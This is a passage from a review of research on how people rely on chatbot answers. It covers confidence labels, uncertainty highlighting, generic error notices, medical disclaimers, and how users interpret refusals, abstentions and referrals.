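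A likely explanation is that people could read the diagram's arguments on each side, see a score for each, and feel that they had checked the answer without consulting a second source. But the same model had produced the answer, the arguments and the scores. If it was mistaken about a drug, it could also produce a mistaken argument with a low uncertainty score. Studying the diagram may also have taken up time that people would otherwise have spent searching, since the groups took about equally long.

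People who used the diagram searched the web for 33.9% of the wrong answers and 15.7% of the right ones, while people with plain answers searched for both at rates that did not differ significantly. The diagram users made fewer checks but aimed them better. Accuracy did not improve in this study, perhaps because the questions were so hard that people often failed to find the error even when they looked. One participant who reported verifying carefully got only half the answers right.

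A simple label can also discourage checking if people misunderstand it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about possible designs for confidence labels. One participant took high confidence to mean that the system had double-checked its answer, so she would not need to. Others read a percentage as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, rather than the chance that the answer was correct. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

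Checking an AI system's answers less does not always lead to more mistakes. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone saw the verdict and the system's certainty as a percentage, and could click to open two evidence documents. Some also saw a written explanation that either justified the verdict or described why the system was more or less certain.

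Among people without a written explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 57% of those given an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those given an explanation of the uncertainty. Yet explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. The explanations discussed or quoted the evidence, so people may have learned enough from them without opening both documents. Counting clicks could therefore underestimate how cautious people were.

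Explanations that present both sides may be more useful than those that only defend the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that showing the model's reasoning, or an explanation in favour of its answer, led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Only a two-sided explanation led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones than seeing the solution alone did. But the diagram in the medical experiment also gave arguments on both sides, and it did not have this effect. Objections may help only users who know enough to judge them.

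### Words, labels and percentages

Warren, Eser and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on 5,151 American adults. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some participants saw no confidence signal, while others saw high or low confidence shown as a label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or wording with source icons.

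Low-confidence signals reduced the average accuracy rating of answers from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale. The effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, or between the four formats. This matches the hypothetical case at the start, in which a hedge makes people equally more doubtful of every answer. The reduction was also very small. Someone who took "30%" literally would expect the answer to be wrong, yet people who saw low-confidence signals still rated the answers as fairly accurate on average.

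These results describe people's impressions, not their behaviour. People may rate an answer as fairly accurate and still check it, especially if it concerns a drug. Each person also saw only one signal, so those who saw a low-confidence answer could not compare it with a high-confidence one from the same chatbot.

Percentages produced lower trust ratings than labels, although most of the people interviewed had said they preferred percentages. Lower trust could be an advantage if the chatbot is often wrong, so a developer can't use either the ratings or the preference to decide which format to use.

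Percentages can also be a less accurate signal than words. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Terranova et al., 2026) tested a model on cases in which it should have expressed uncertainty. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words and in 80% when it had to give a number on a scale. An experiment cannot detect this problem if the researchers assign the percentages themselves, as Warren, Eser and colleagues did.

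### Why highlighting helped in one experiment and not in others

Besides Villavicencio and colleagues, at least two other groups have highlighted words or numbers that a model gave a low probability. They used similar signals but got conflicting results.

The most favourable result comes from *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023). In its second experiment, 120 people used an AI search tool to decide which of two cars had more cargo space relative to its length. The tool usually gave correct measurements in the first two tasks, but its first reply in the third task often contained a mistake. In that third task, 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw low-confidence numbers in red and 58% of those who also saw high-confidence numbers in green.

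People achieved this by checking the tool's answers, and highlighting increased checking mainly where it was needed. Among people with highlighting who began by asking for the full comparison, five of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question in the second task, when the tool was usually right, and 15 of 31 did so in the third. Among people with plain text who began the same way, only two of 19 followed up in each task, although all 19 had received a wrong answer in the third.

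In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) found much less benefit. They gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from a law-school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again. For one group, the least probable words in the advice were red and somewhat more probable ones were pink.

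On the logic questions, people who saw the highlighting were significantly better at resisting wrong advice. They also seemed less willing to switch to right advice, though the decrease was not statistically significant. Bo and colleagues divided the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means that people cannot tell right advice from wrong. Highlighting did not raise the ratio significantly. In the jar task, it made people less likely to adopt a helpful estimate in full.

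Differences in the signals' accuracy probably explain much of the conflict. In the car experiment, the researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first in the third task, which made red numbers a good guide to errors. In the medical experiment, Villavicencio and colleagues kept the model's own uncertainty scores, including cases where it was overconfident about a wrong answer, because users of real systems would face the same problem. The car experiment therefore tested whether people can use a good signal, whereas the medical experiment tested whether a typical signal helps them.

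The tasks also differed in how easily people could act on the signal. In the car experiment, a red number identified one fact to check, and people could quickly run another query to check it. Bo and colleagues chose questions that people could not answer with a search engine. Their participants could think harder about a highlighted word, but with no outside source to consult, they could mainly just trust or reject the advice. Highlighting would also not reveal an invalid argument in which every word is highly probable.

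However, checking was unrealistically effective in the car experiment. People who asked the same tool again usually got the right answer, because the researchers had supplied it. An ordinary chatbot might repeat its mistake.

Highlighting increased agreement in the medical experiment but reduced reliance on the logic questions, perhaps partly because the experiments measured different outcomes. Bo and colleagues counted how often people abandoned an answer they had already given. Villavicencio and colleagues asked for only one answer, after people had seen the AI's. People who have their own answer can return to it when the AI's looks doubtful, but people who know nothing about a disease have no answer to return to. The experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate this effect. A direct test would use the same questions and highlighting in both procedures.

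Participants in these experiments saw no more than eight AI answers, so they had little chance to learn how well a signal predicted whether an answer was right. Warren, Eser and colleagues told participants whether the chatbot's answer had been right, but only for one answer. After that, trust depended overwhelmingly on whether the answer was right, and the differences between types of signal disappeared. Over months of use, a person might learn that a chatbot's "low confidence" answers are usually right, or discover that they are usually wrong and begin to check them, but a single session can't show which will happen.

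### Choosing what to check in a long answer

Even accurate highlighting may mark more passages in a long answer than anyone has time to check. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested *U-Lens*, a system that ranks doubtful passages by priority, explains the concern with each one and suggests what to do, such as searching for a source. They compared it with an interface that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both used the same method to score sentences, but U-Lens also picked out smaller passages and possible contradictions.

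Eighteen regular chatbot users, aged 18 to 26, tried both interfaces on different texts. They had to prepare each text for a teammate and could make only five checks. They used an average of 1.75 checks on passages that contained no error when they had the labels, compared with 0.13 when they had U-Lens. They also finished faster with U-Lens, in about 22 minutes instead of 29.

When people checked a passage, they correctly judged whether it was right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% of the time with the labels. The sample was small, and the difference was not statistically significant. Mei and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the list directed people to errors, but not that it helped them recognise an error once they were looking at it.

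The texts also contained enough errors to make a list useful, because the researchers had excluded nearly flawless texts, along with overwhelmingly inaccurate ones. In a text with only one error, most of the passages on such a list would be correct. A list for any text might also omit an error that the user would otherwise have noticed. To measure the harm from such omissions, a researcher would have to count the errors left in the version that reaches the teammate, including those in passages the system never listed.

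## Do general notices that AI makes mistakes change behaviour?

Many chatbots display some version of the notice "AI can make mistakes". Unlike a list of doubtful passages, the notice applies equally to every answer, so it can't direct users to possible errors. It can still help if it makes people check more and their checks find errors. Experiments on such notices have produced conflicting results, with the clearest benefits in tasks where people could work out for themselves that the AI was wrong.

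### The case against general warnings

A review of 18 studies by Blanchard and colleagues concludes that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but have the weakest and most mixed effects. The studies looked at people using AI for tasks such as choosing a car, diagnosing a patient or planning a trip. According to the review's table, all 18 examined reliance, but only six also examined verification and only two also examined skepticism. None examined all three.

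Blanchard and colleagues suggest this is because a general warning reminds people that errors are possible without identifying the risky answers or making them easier to check. Source citations make checking easier and had more reliable effects. A company may also undermine its notice by advertising its system as reliable.

This explanation is plausible, but the verdict on general warnings depends on very few experiments. The review cites two where such warnings failed. It also calls the experiment by Bo and colleagues the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. But the review's table lists that experiment as examining only reliance, and the general notice in it improved people's use of advice on one task.

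### ChatGPT's own notice

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the standard notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases with two possible diagnoses each. After choosing a diagnosis, students saw an argument for the other one, attributed to ChatGPT, and could change their minds. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

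This result doesn't rule out a sizeable effect. Given the confidence interval, the notice could have more than halved or more than doubled the odds that students changed their minds. Students followed little of the advice even without a notice, so there was little reliance to reduce. Because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, the trial couldn't show whether students were wrong to change their minds.

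*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested the same notice on misleading text. In the first experiment, 603 American adults read either an unrelated article or a one-sided case for trickle-down economics that ChatGPT had helped to write. Some saw ChatGPT's notice after the misleading article, while others first read a 174-word explanation of why AI can produce biased or false text. Everyone then rated their agreement with claims about trickle-down economics and their trust in AI-generated information.

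The notice had no significant effect on trust in AI or agreement with the article's claims. The explanation lowered trust but not agreement. People can therefore become warier of AI in general and still accept what they have just read, perhaps because they don't know enough economics to find the flaws.

A second experiment, with 620 people, added a correction after the article. It summarised the main criticisms of the theory and said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading. The correction reduced agreement with the misleading claims, but only people who read both the explanation and the correction ended up with views statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never seen the misleading arguments. A chatbot's developer could attach such a correction only to an answer they knew was wrong, and it would be better to fix that answer.

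More detailed disclaimers can even make a text seem more credible. In one of the three experiments in *Always Check Important Information!*, a basic disclaimer did not change how people perceived scientific information written by AI, but disclaimers describing either the strengths or the limitations of AI raised its credibility. Readers may take frankness about limitations as a sign of honesty.

### Warnings that helped

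Bo and colleagues ended every piece of advice, right or wrong, with the same one-sentence notice to "verify this information" and fit it to the user's own problem, because the AI might not know their full circumstances. On the law-school logic questions, people who initially disagreed with wrong advice switched to it 44% of the time with the notice and 56% without it. They switched to right advice 71% of the time with the notice and 66% without it. The ratio of the switching rate for right advice to the rate for wrong advice rose from 1.17 to 1.62, a significant improvement that neither highlighting nor advice that only implied its answer achieved.

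The notice also seemed to make people's confidence more appropriate. Their confidence rose less after they adopted wrong advice than after they adopted right advice, which was not true of any other group.

However, the improvement in the ratio was only just significant (p = 0.04), and it was one of a dozen such comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. The notice did not significantly improve the ratio when people estimated the number of beans in a jar, nor did it significantly improve the accuracy of final answers on either task. The researchers had asked participants not to consult other sources, so participants could only "verify" an answer by thinking about it again.

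Three experiments that the review does not cover provide stronger evidence. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether images of tissue had more dark or light cells. For the first 60 images, most participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI, which was wrong on ten of these images, all with the same ratio of dark to light cells. Participants then judged 25 more images without the AI, to test whether they had acquired its bias and would keep making the same mistake.

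Participants who received a warning saw it once, before the task. In the first experiment, with 175 students, the warning described the AI's accuracy as either "20% wrong" or "80% correct". In the other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people, it was a general statement that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased or mistaken. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of image that the AI got wrong.

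| Experiment | Group | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | Told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | No warning | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising an AI's errors rather than its accuracy. Their first experiment gives only weak support for this, because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. The general warning worked well in Experiment 2, with a benefit of about 13 percentage points while the AI was on. When Experiment 3 repeated the warning, that benefit fell to a non-significant three points.

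After the AI was switched off in Experiment 3, unwarned people made significantly more errors than people who had never had it, while warned people did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the bias people acquired. But the difference between warned and unwarned people was not significant. In Experiments 2 and 3 combined, the error rate after the AI was switched off was about 14% with a warning and 26% without one, so the warning seems likely to have given some protection.

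Even after a warning, people using the AI made more errors than people working alone. Over all 60 images in Experiment 3, the error rate was about 6% for people with the AI, whether or not they had seen a warning, and about 3% for people without it.

Most unwarned people also noticed that the AI made mistakes. In Experiment 1, they estimated afterwards that it had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. They had still copied many of its errors, so knowing roughly how often a system fails is evidently not enough for people to catch its mistakes.

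### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in what the warnings said, when they appeared and how easily people could find an error without help.

| Experiment | Content of the warning | When it appeared | Could people find the error alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kıyak and colleagues | ChatGPT's notice | With the AI's advice | No, both diagnoses fitted |
| Spearing and colleagues | ChatGPT's notice | After the article | Probably seldom |
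| Spearing and colleagues | Why AI text can be false | Before the article | Probably seldom |
| Bo and colleagues, logic | Verify and adapt the advice | After each piece of advice | Sometimes, with effort |
| Bo and colleagues, jars | Verify and adapt the advice | After each piece of advice | Only roughly |
| Vicente and Matute | The AI's error rate, or that AI can err | Once, before the task | Nearly always |

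Timing does not explain the pattern. Vicente and Matute's warnings came before the task, but so did the explanation that did not protect readers of the economics article. The notice that helped on the logic questions came after the advice. Wording doesn't explain the pattern well either, since both ChatGPT's notice and the one Bo and colleagues used include an instruction to check.

The results fit better with the idea that warnings help when people can find the error. A warned person can recount the cells or reread the logic puzzle, but can't count beans hidden in the middle of a jar. This explanation is tentative, because none of these experiments varied how hard the error was to find while keeping the warning the same. It also doesn't explain why the warning had so little effect in Experiment 3 while the AI was on, even though the task was as easy as before.

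### Saying where the system fails

A more specific warning identifies the kinds of cases a system tends to get wrong. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested such warnings on 225 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were fake, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone and others had a simulated AI, which the researchers described as 90% accurate. Each person saw 20 ordinary items, on which the AI was right 95% of the time, and ten items from two categories on which it was right 40% or 20% of the time. Some of the people with the AI also saw a message beside each of these ten items giving the AI's accuracy on that type of item.

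In Blanchard and colleagues' study, people who saw these descriptions were more accurate than people without AI in two of the three tasks, but they were not significantly more accurate overall in any task than people who had the AI without descriptions. The descriptions significantly improved accuracy over the plain AI in only one of the six categories in which the AI was weak, two species of woodpecker. People could tell these birds apart once they knew not to trust the AI. These results are more modest than the authors' claim that the descriptions improved verification and appropriate reliance "across three domains".

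The hotel reviews show that people can fail to use even a very informative warning. The AI was right only 20% of the time about reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Every review was either genuine or fake, so people could have been right about 80% of these by always choosing the opposite of the AI's verdict. Yet the descriptions did not significantly improve accuracy on these reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people did not know whether to override the AI. They may not have realised that reversing its verdict would usually give the right answer.

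### Constant notices and missing ones

Participants in these experiments saw general warnings only a few times, whereas a regular chatbot user may see the same notice thousands of times. Habituation could make that user stop noticing it. The user could also notice it but learn that it doesn't help tell wrong answers from correct ones, because it appears on every answer. If 50 answers in 1,000 are wrong, someone who checked an answer every time the notice appeared would check 950 correct answers.

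A researcher could distinguish these explanations by changing the notice's colour and position after several weeks. If people had become habituated to the notice, the change should lead more of them to notice it and check answers. If they had judged it uninformative, more of them might notice it, but they should check no more than before.

Habituation may even have affected the short experiments. In both cases where a standard notice failed, it used ChatGPT's own wording, which many participants had probably seen before, while the warnings that helped were new to them. Researchers could test this by showing some people the familiar sentence and others a new one with the same meaning.

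Bo and colleagues expect a fixed notice to lose its effect over time. They suggest varying where it appears or showing it only when errors are especially likely. But labelling only some answers could cause what misinformation researchers call the implied-truth effect. When some headlines carry a warning, readers may assume that the others have passed a check, and so believe them more than if there were no warnings.

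Testing for an implied-truth effect in AI answers requires showing the same unlabelled answers to two groups, one that sees labels on other answers and one that sees no labels. The medical search experiment by Kim and colleagues, which hedged half of the answers, allows roughly this comparison. People who saw first-person hedges on some answers were less likely to accept unhedged wrong answers than people who saw no hedges, which is the opposite of an implied-truth effect.

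Cabrera and colleagues' results lean the other way. They report that people relied more on the AI for items without a description when other items had one. On hotel reviews without a description, people who saw descriptions on other reviews were about 20 percentage points more accurate than people without AI, compared with about 14 points for people who had the AI but no descriptions. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant. Any extra reliance would have been useful here because the AI was nearly always right about items without a description, but it would be harmful if the descriptions missed many errors.

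### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots have also varied in how often they add disclaimers to medical answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 questions based on common health searches to models released from 2022 to 2025, asking each question three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer included a statement that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

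The only 2022 model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the 2022 figure reflects one company's choices. The 2024 models also differed greatly from one another, with Gemini 1.5 Flash including a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. The researchers accessed the models directly rather than through the companies' apps, so they did not count any notices the apps display around an answer.

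GPT-3.5 Turbo attached disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. If the implied-truth effect applies to chatbots, a user who had seen disclaimers on mental health answers might have put too much trust in an answer about combining two drugs because it had none.

Sharma and colleagues also tested models on 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure does not match their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four 2025 models, included disclaimers in 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. Weighting the four models equally gives an average of about 10%, which is a much smaller decline. Models that interpreted the images more accurately tended to include fewer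 disclaimers, so part of the decline may have coincided with a real fall in errors.

The definition of a disclaimer matters even more. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) did, and found that 97% of 908 answers from four models available in mid-2025 recommended consulting a professional. So models had largely stopped saying that they were not doctors, but still advised people to see one.

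Other disclaimer counts also don't fit a simple decline. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues found none in the November 2024 version's answers about mammograms. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models on back pain and found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions but 28% of answers about images. These differences are probably due to the questions asked and how disclaimers were defined, as well as to the models.

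It is also unclear whether patients are much worse off without a disclaimer. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people whether they would seek a second opinion after reading each of 15 chatbot answers. Depending on the answer, 50% to 89% said they would when there was a disclaimer, and 41% to 88% when there wasn't. The study did not vary disclaimers independently of the advice, so these ranges can't isolate the disclaimers' effect. The 89% was for an answer that told a user with heartburn to "just ignore it", which most participants had recognised as inaccurate advice.

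Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to carry a disclaimer adapted to the severity of the case. Adapting the disclaimer is probably more useful than including one in every answer. A father asking about a painkiller gains little from reading that a chatbot is not a doctor, but he can act on a reminder to check that the strength on the bottle matches the one the chatbot assumed.

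## What do people conclude when a model refuses, abstains or refers them elsewhere?

A chatbot could refuse to give the father a dose instead of giving one with a disclaimer. If it replies "I can't help with that", he won't get a wrong dose from it, but his child is still in pain and he has to decide what to do next. His decision will depend on why he thinks the chatbot didn't answer, and that reply gives no reason.

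### Four reasons for the same sentence

A model may decline to answer because it lacks the information or because it can't do something the answer requires, such as read a photograph of the bottle. The developer's rules may forbid it to give doses for children. Or it may treat the request as unethical, as it might if the father had asked how much medicine would make a child sleep through a party. Each reason calls for a different response, and mistaking one for another can do harm.

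| True reason | Sensible next step | A harmful misreading |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know | Look in another source | He thinks a rule is in the way, and rephrases the question until the model guesses |
| The model can't do it | Type in what the label says | He thinks the answer is unknown, and gives up |
| A rule forbids it | Ask a pharmacist | He thinks the model doesn't know, and concludes that no safe dose has been established |
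| The model treats the request as wrong | Reconsider the plan, or clear up a misunderstanding | He thinks it is a technical fault, and finds the figure elsewhere |

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified refusals by the reason the model gave. The researchers sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, and used GPT-5.5 to classify the responses. In a check on 77 refusals, GPT-5.5 chose the same reason as the researchers 94% of the time.

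The models refused 77% of the requests. In 70% of these refusals, they said the request was harmful, improper or illegal. They gave no reason in 23%, cited their own rules in 6% and said they were unable to comply in 1%. These proportions varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o, an older model, gave no reason in 92%.

These figures don't show how often chatbots say "I don't know" in everyday use, because every request in the study was harmful. They also describe only the reasons models stated. A model can call a request unethical when it refused only because of a company rule. Li and colleagues accept that ethical reasons and company rules overlap, since human values shape the rules. The study had no users, so it can't show what anyone concluded from the refusals.

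Some users may not realise that a model has refused. About 10% of the refusals were implicit, so readers had to infer that the model would not comply. In 39%, the model then gave substantial help with something else. A user who receives a long answer to a related question could easily mistake it for an answer to their own.

### Asking users for the reason

A tester could therefore begin by asking, "Did the chatbot do what you asked?" People who say no would then be asked, "Why do you think it didn't?" They would answer first in their own words, then by choosing from the four reasons and "The message doesn't include a reason". If the chatbot said only "I can't help with that", the last option is correct. Someone who confidently picks one of the four reasons is guessing, even if the guess is right.

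To test whether people identify the true reason for a refusal, the tester must know that reason. The model's own explanation is weak evidence, so it is safer to cause the refusal deliberately. The tester could remove the relevant page from the documents a system searches, switch off its ability to read images, add a rule against answering, or send a request that the developer's policy classes as harmful. Participants would then see all four kinds of refusal in the system's usual wording.

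A single score could hide a common error. Suppose a participant sees ten refusals of each of four kinds and attributes all 40 to company rules. They will be right about every refusal that a rule did cause, but they have learned nothing from the messages. A table comparing the true reasons with the participant's answers would reveal this. The tester should also ask what the participant would do next, because some confusions matter more than others. A user who can't tell "a rule forbids it" from "the model doesn't know" may still sensibly call a pharmacist in both cases.

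### More satisfied with a false answer

Researchers studying refusals have mostly measured whether people like them. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, compared people's reactions to correct answers, false answers and refusals. They showed 599 American adults 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance, with responses that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. The researchers had prompted the models to write both a correct and a false answer to each question.

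One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two, and another two saw four. In each pair, one group's refusals consisted only of "I'm unable to answer that question" or a near-identical sentence. The other group's refusals also included a reason, either that the AI had found too little information or that the information conflicted. Every group saw equal numbers of correct and false answers.

Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals. The reported differences imply average ratings of about 3.8, 3.0 and 1.4 on a five-point scale. They also rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, by about 0.8 points out of five.

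Nahar and colleagues conclude that people may prefer an answer to a refusal even when the answer is incorrect. But participants didn't know which answers were incorrect. They rated the accuracy of all answers at 3.5 on average, so the false ones must have averaged about 3.1, slightly above the middle of the scale. Most participants seem to have been unsure about the false answers, and it is reasonable to prefer an answer that may be right to no answer, particularly when being wrong has no consequences. The experiment would be better evidence of people's priorities if participants had lost money by acting on a false answer.

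Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable, but only when they were rare. Average satisfaction with the refusals rose from 1.23 to 1.91 when people saw two of them, but the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 when they saw four was not significant. Even in the group that saw two refusals with reasons, satisfaction across all 18 responses was slightly lower than in the group that saw none (3.21 compared with 3.38).

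These ratings show why satisfaction is a poor measure of comprehension. The researchers assigned the two reasons to questions by design, so neither described anything the AI had found. A false explanation therefore raised satisfaction, and a participant who believed it would have been wrong about why the AI refused. Someone may also be annoyed because they correctly understand that the AI lacks the information.

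Satisfaction ratings would also mislead a developer about when a model should abstain. False answers averaged about 3.0 and the best-liked refusals 1.91, so ratings like these would favour a guess over an abstention even if the guess were certain to be wrong. This matters because developers use people's ratings to train models. Overall opinions of the system are no better as a guide, since they didn't differ significantly between the five groups even though people strongly disliked the individual refusals.

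Nahar and colleagues measured participants' need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty. People who scored high on it rated the system that never refused 0.41 points above the others, while people with average or low scores showed no such difference. High scorers were also slightly worse at telling correct answers from false ones. They rated correct answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for people with low scores. Removing refusals to please these users would expose them to more false answers, which they are less likely to notice.

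### What an abstention implies about the other answers

Users can also learn from a system's abstentions how far to trust the answers it does give. In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is high enough, and otherwise defers to a person. Suppose a chatbot would get 80 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but it abstains on the 20 it is least sure about. If those include 12 of the 20 questions it would have got wrong, only eight of its 80 answers will be wrong, and its accuracy will rise from 80% to 90%. A user who knows this should trust its answers more than if it had answered every question. They should also treat the 20 unanswered questions as unusually hard, which is a reason to doubt their own first guess.

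If the chatbot abstained on 20 of the 100 questions at random, it would avoid about four of its 20 errors and still make the other 16 in its 80 answers. Its accuracy on those answers would still be about 80%, and an abstention would not indicate how hard a question was.

Participants in the refusal experiment rated the system's answers as no more accurate, and no more confident, when it sometimes refused than when it never did. Nahar and colleagues take this to mean that people see a refusal as a sign of uncertainty about that one question and don't infer that the system has a higher standard for answering the rest.

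The ratings were correct, however, because half of the answers were false in every group, so the systems that refused were no more accurate than the one that didn't. Participants couldn't have known this in advance, so the result suggests that people don't automatically assume a refusing system is more reliable. It can't show whether people would notice if a refusing system were more reliable. Testing that would require one system that abstains mostly on questions it would get wrong, another that abstains at random, and enough questions for people to learn the difference.

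Nahar and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people considered systems that withheld uncertain predictions just as competent and trustworthy as systems that always made a prediction. This may reassure developers who fear that abstaining will drive users away. But if withholding uncertain predictions made the remaining ones more accurate, people who trusted both systems equally trusted the selective one too little.

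### An adviser that is sometimes silent

People may draw better conclusions from an abstention if someone explains the abstention policy beforehand. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tried this with personal finance in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. Participants faced eight problems, such as how to invest retirement savings, each with two good options and two or three bad ones. They chose an option, saw a message from an AI and could then change their choice. They never found out whether they had been right.

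For one group, the AI gave advice on every problem. The other group read that the AI would give advice only when this "would be highly valuable", and on two of the middle four problems it displayed "No advice available." On the last two problems, both groups received good advice that always differed from their first choice, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to it. The study had 455 participants after the researchers excluded people who failed checks of attention or understanding of the instructions.

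The effect depended on how people rated their own financial expertise. The researchers classed the top 30% (115 people) as experts without requiring any qualifications.

| Last two problems | AI always advised | AI was sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts who took the advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Self-rated experts' correct final answers | 78% | 87% |
| Others who took the advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |
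| Others' correct final answers | 90% | 85% |

The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant, but the fall among non-experts was not significant by itself, so the evidence that abstention discourages less confident people from taking advice is weak. People's view of their own expertise predicted how they responded to abstention, but the accuracy of their first answers did not.

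Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' reaction to cognitive burden, the effort of comparing each recommendation with one's own judgement and deciding which to follow. Experts reported less burden when the AI sometimes gave no recommendation than when it always gave one (2.14 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), while non-experts reported 2.81 in both cases. Fewer recommendations mean less work for a confident person, but someone who is unsure still has to solve the problem when the AI gives no recommendation.

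This explanation is plausible but accounts for little of the effect. The researchers estimate that lower burden produced 2.3 points of the roughly 15-percentage-point increase in experts' acceptance. They also measured burden after all the decisions, so people who had found the advice easy to accept may have remembered it as less demanding.

The AI's occasional silence seems to have kept experts from becoming less willing to take its advice. On problems they had first got wrong, experts who always received advice took it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Experts whose AI was sometimes silent took it 61% of the time before the first silence and 67% afterwards. The decline in the first group resembles alert fatigue among doctors, but there were few experts in the study. Also, where one AI was silent, the other recommended a different good option even if the participant had already chosen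 a good one, so experts may have tired specifically of pointless corrections. The researchers found no link between the number of disagreements experts had seen and their later acceptance of advice, but with only 55 experts in that group, they could easily have missed one.

The researchers chose at random which problems the AI would be silent on, although participants had read that it was selective. This was a sensible way to separate people's reactions to silence from the benefits of better advice, but it means the experiment can't show whether a real abstaining system would help. During the middle four problems, people whose AI was sometimes silent ended up with 83% of answers correct, compared with 91% for the others, because they missed good advice. A system that withheld mostly bad advice might have had the opposite effect.

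The instructions also left unclear what the AI's silence meant. If an AI gives advice only when it would be valuable, silence could mean that the user is doing well without it, which is a reason for confidence, or that the AI has no reliable advice to give, which is a reason for doubt. The researchers checked whether participants knew that the AI would sometimes be silent, but did not ask what they took the silence to mean. Asking participants after each silence why they thought the AI had given no advice would have shown whether experts were relieved because they thought it agreed with them.

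### Where correct medical advice gets lost

A referral seems easier to understand than no answer because it tells the user where to go, but to follow it correctly the user also has to know how soon to go and how strongly the chatbot's answer supports going. People may take "see a doctor" as a response to their particular symptoms or as something the company adds to every answer. The second reading would be reasonable if the chatbot gave the same advice for all symptoms.

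*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what care to seek. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill at home and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Participants chose one of five levels of care and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. Each group supplied 600 responses.

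When given the full scenarios, the models chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time on average, ranging from 48.8% for Llama 3 to 64.7% for GPT-4o. People using the same models were right less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group's rate. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

The gap was much larger for medical conditions. The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when working alone, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. Bean and colleagues searched the conversations and found roughly where the information was lost.

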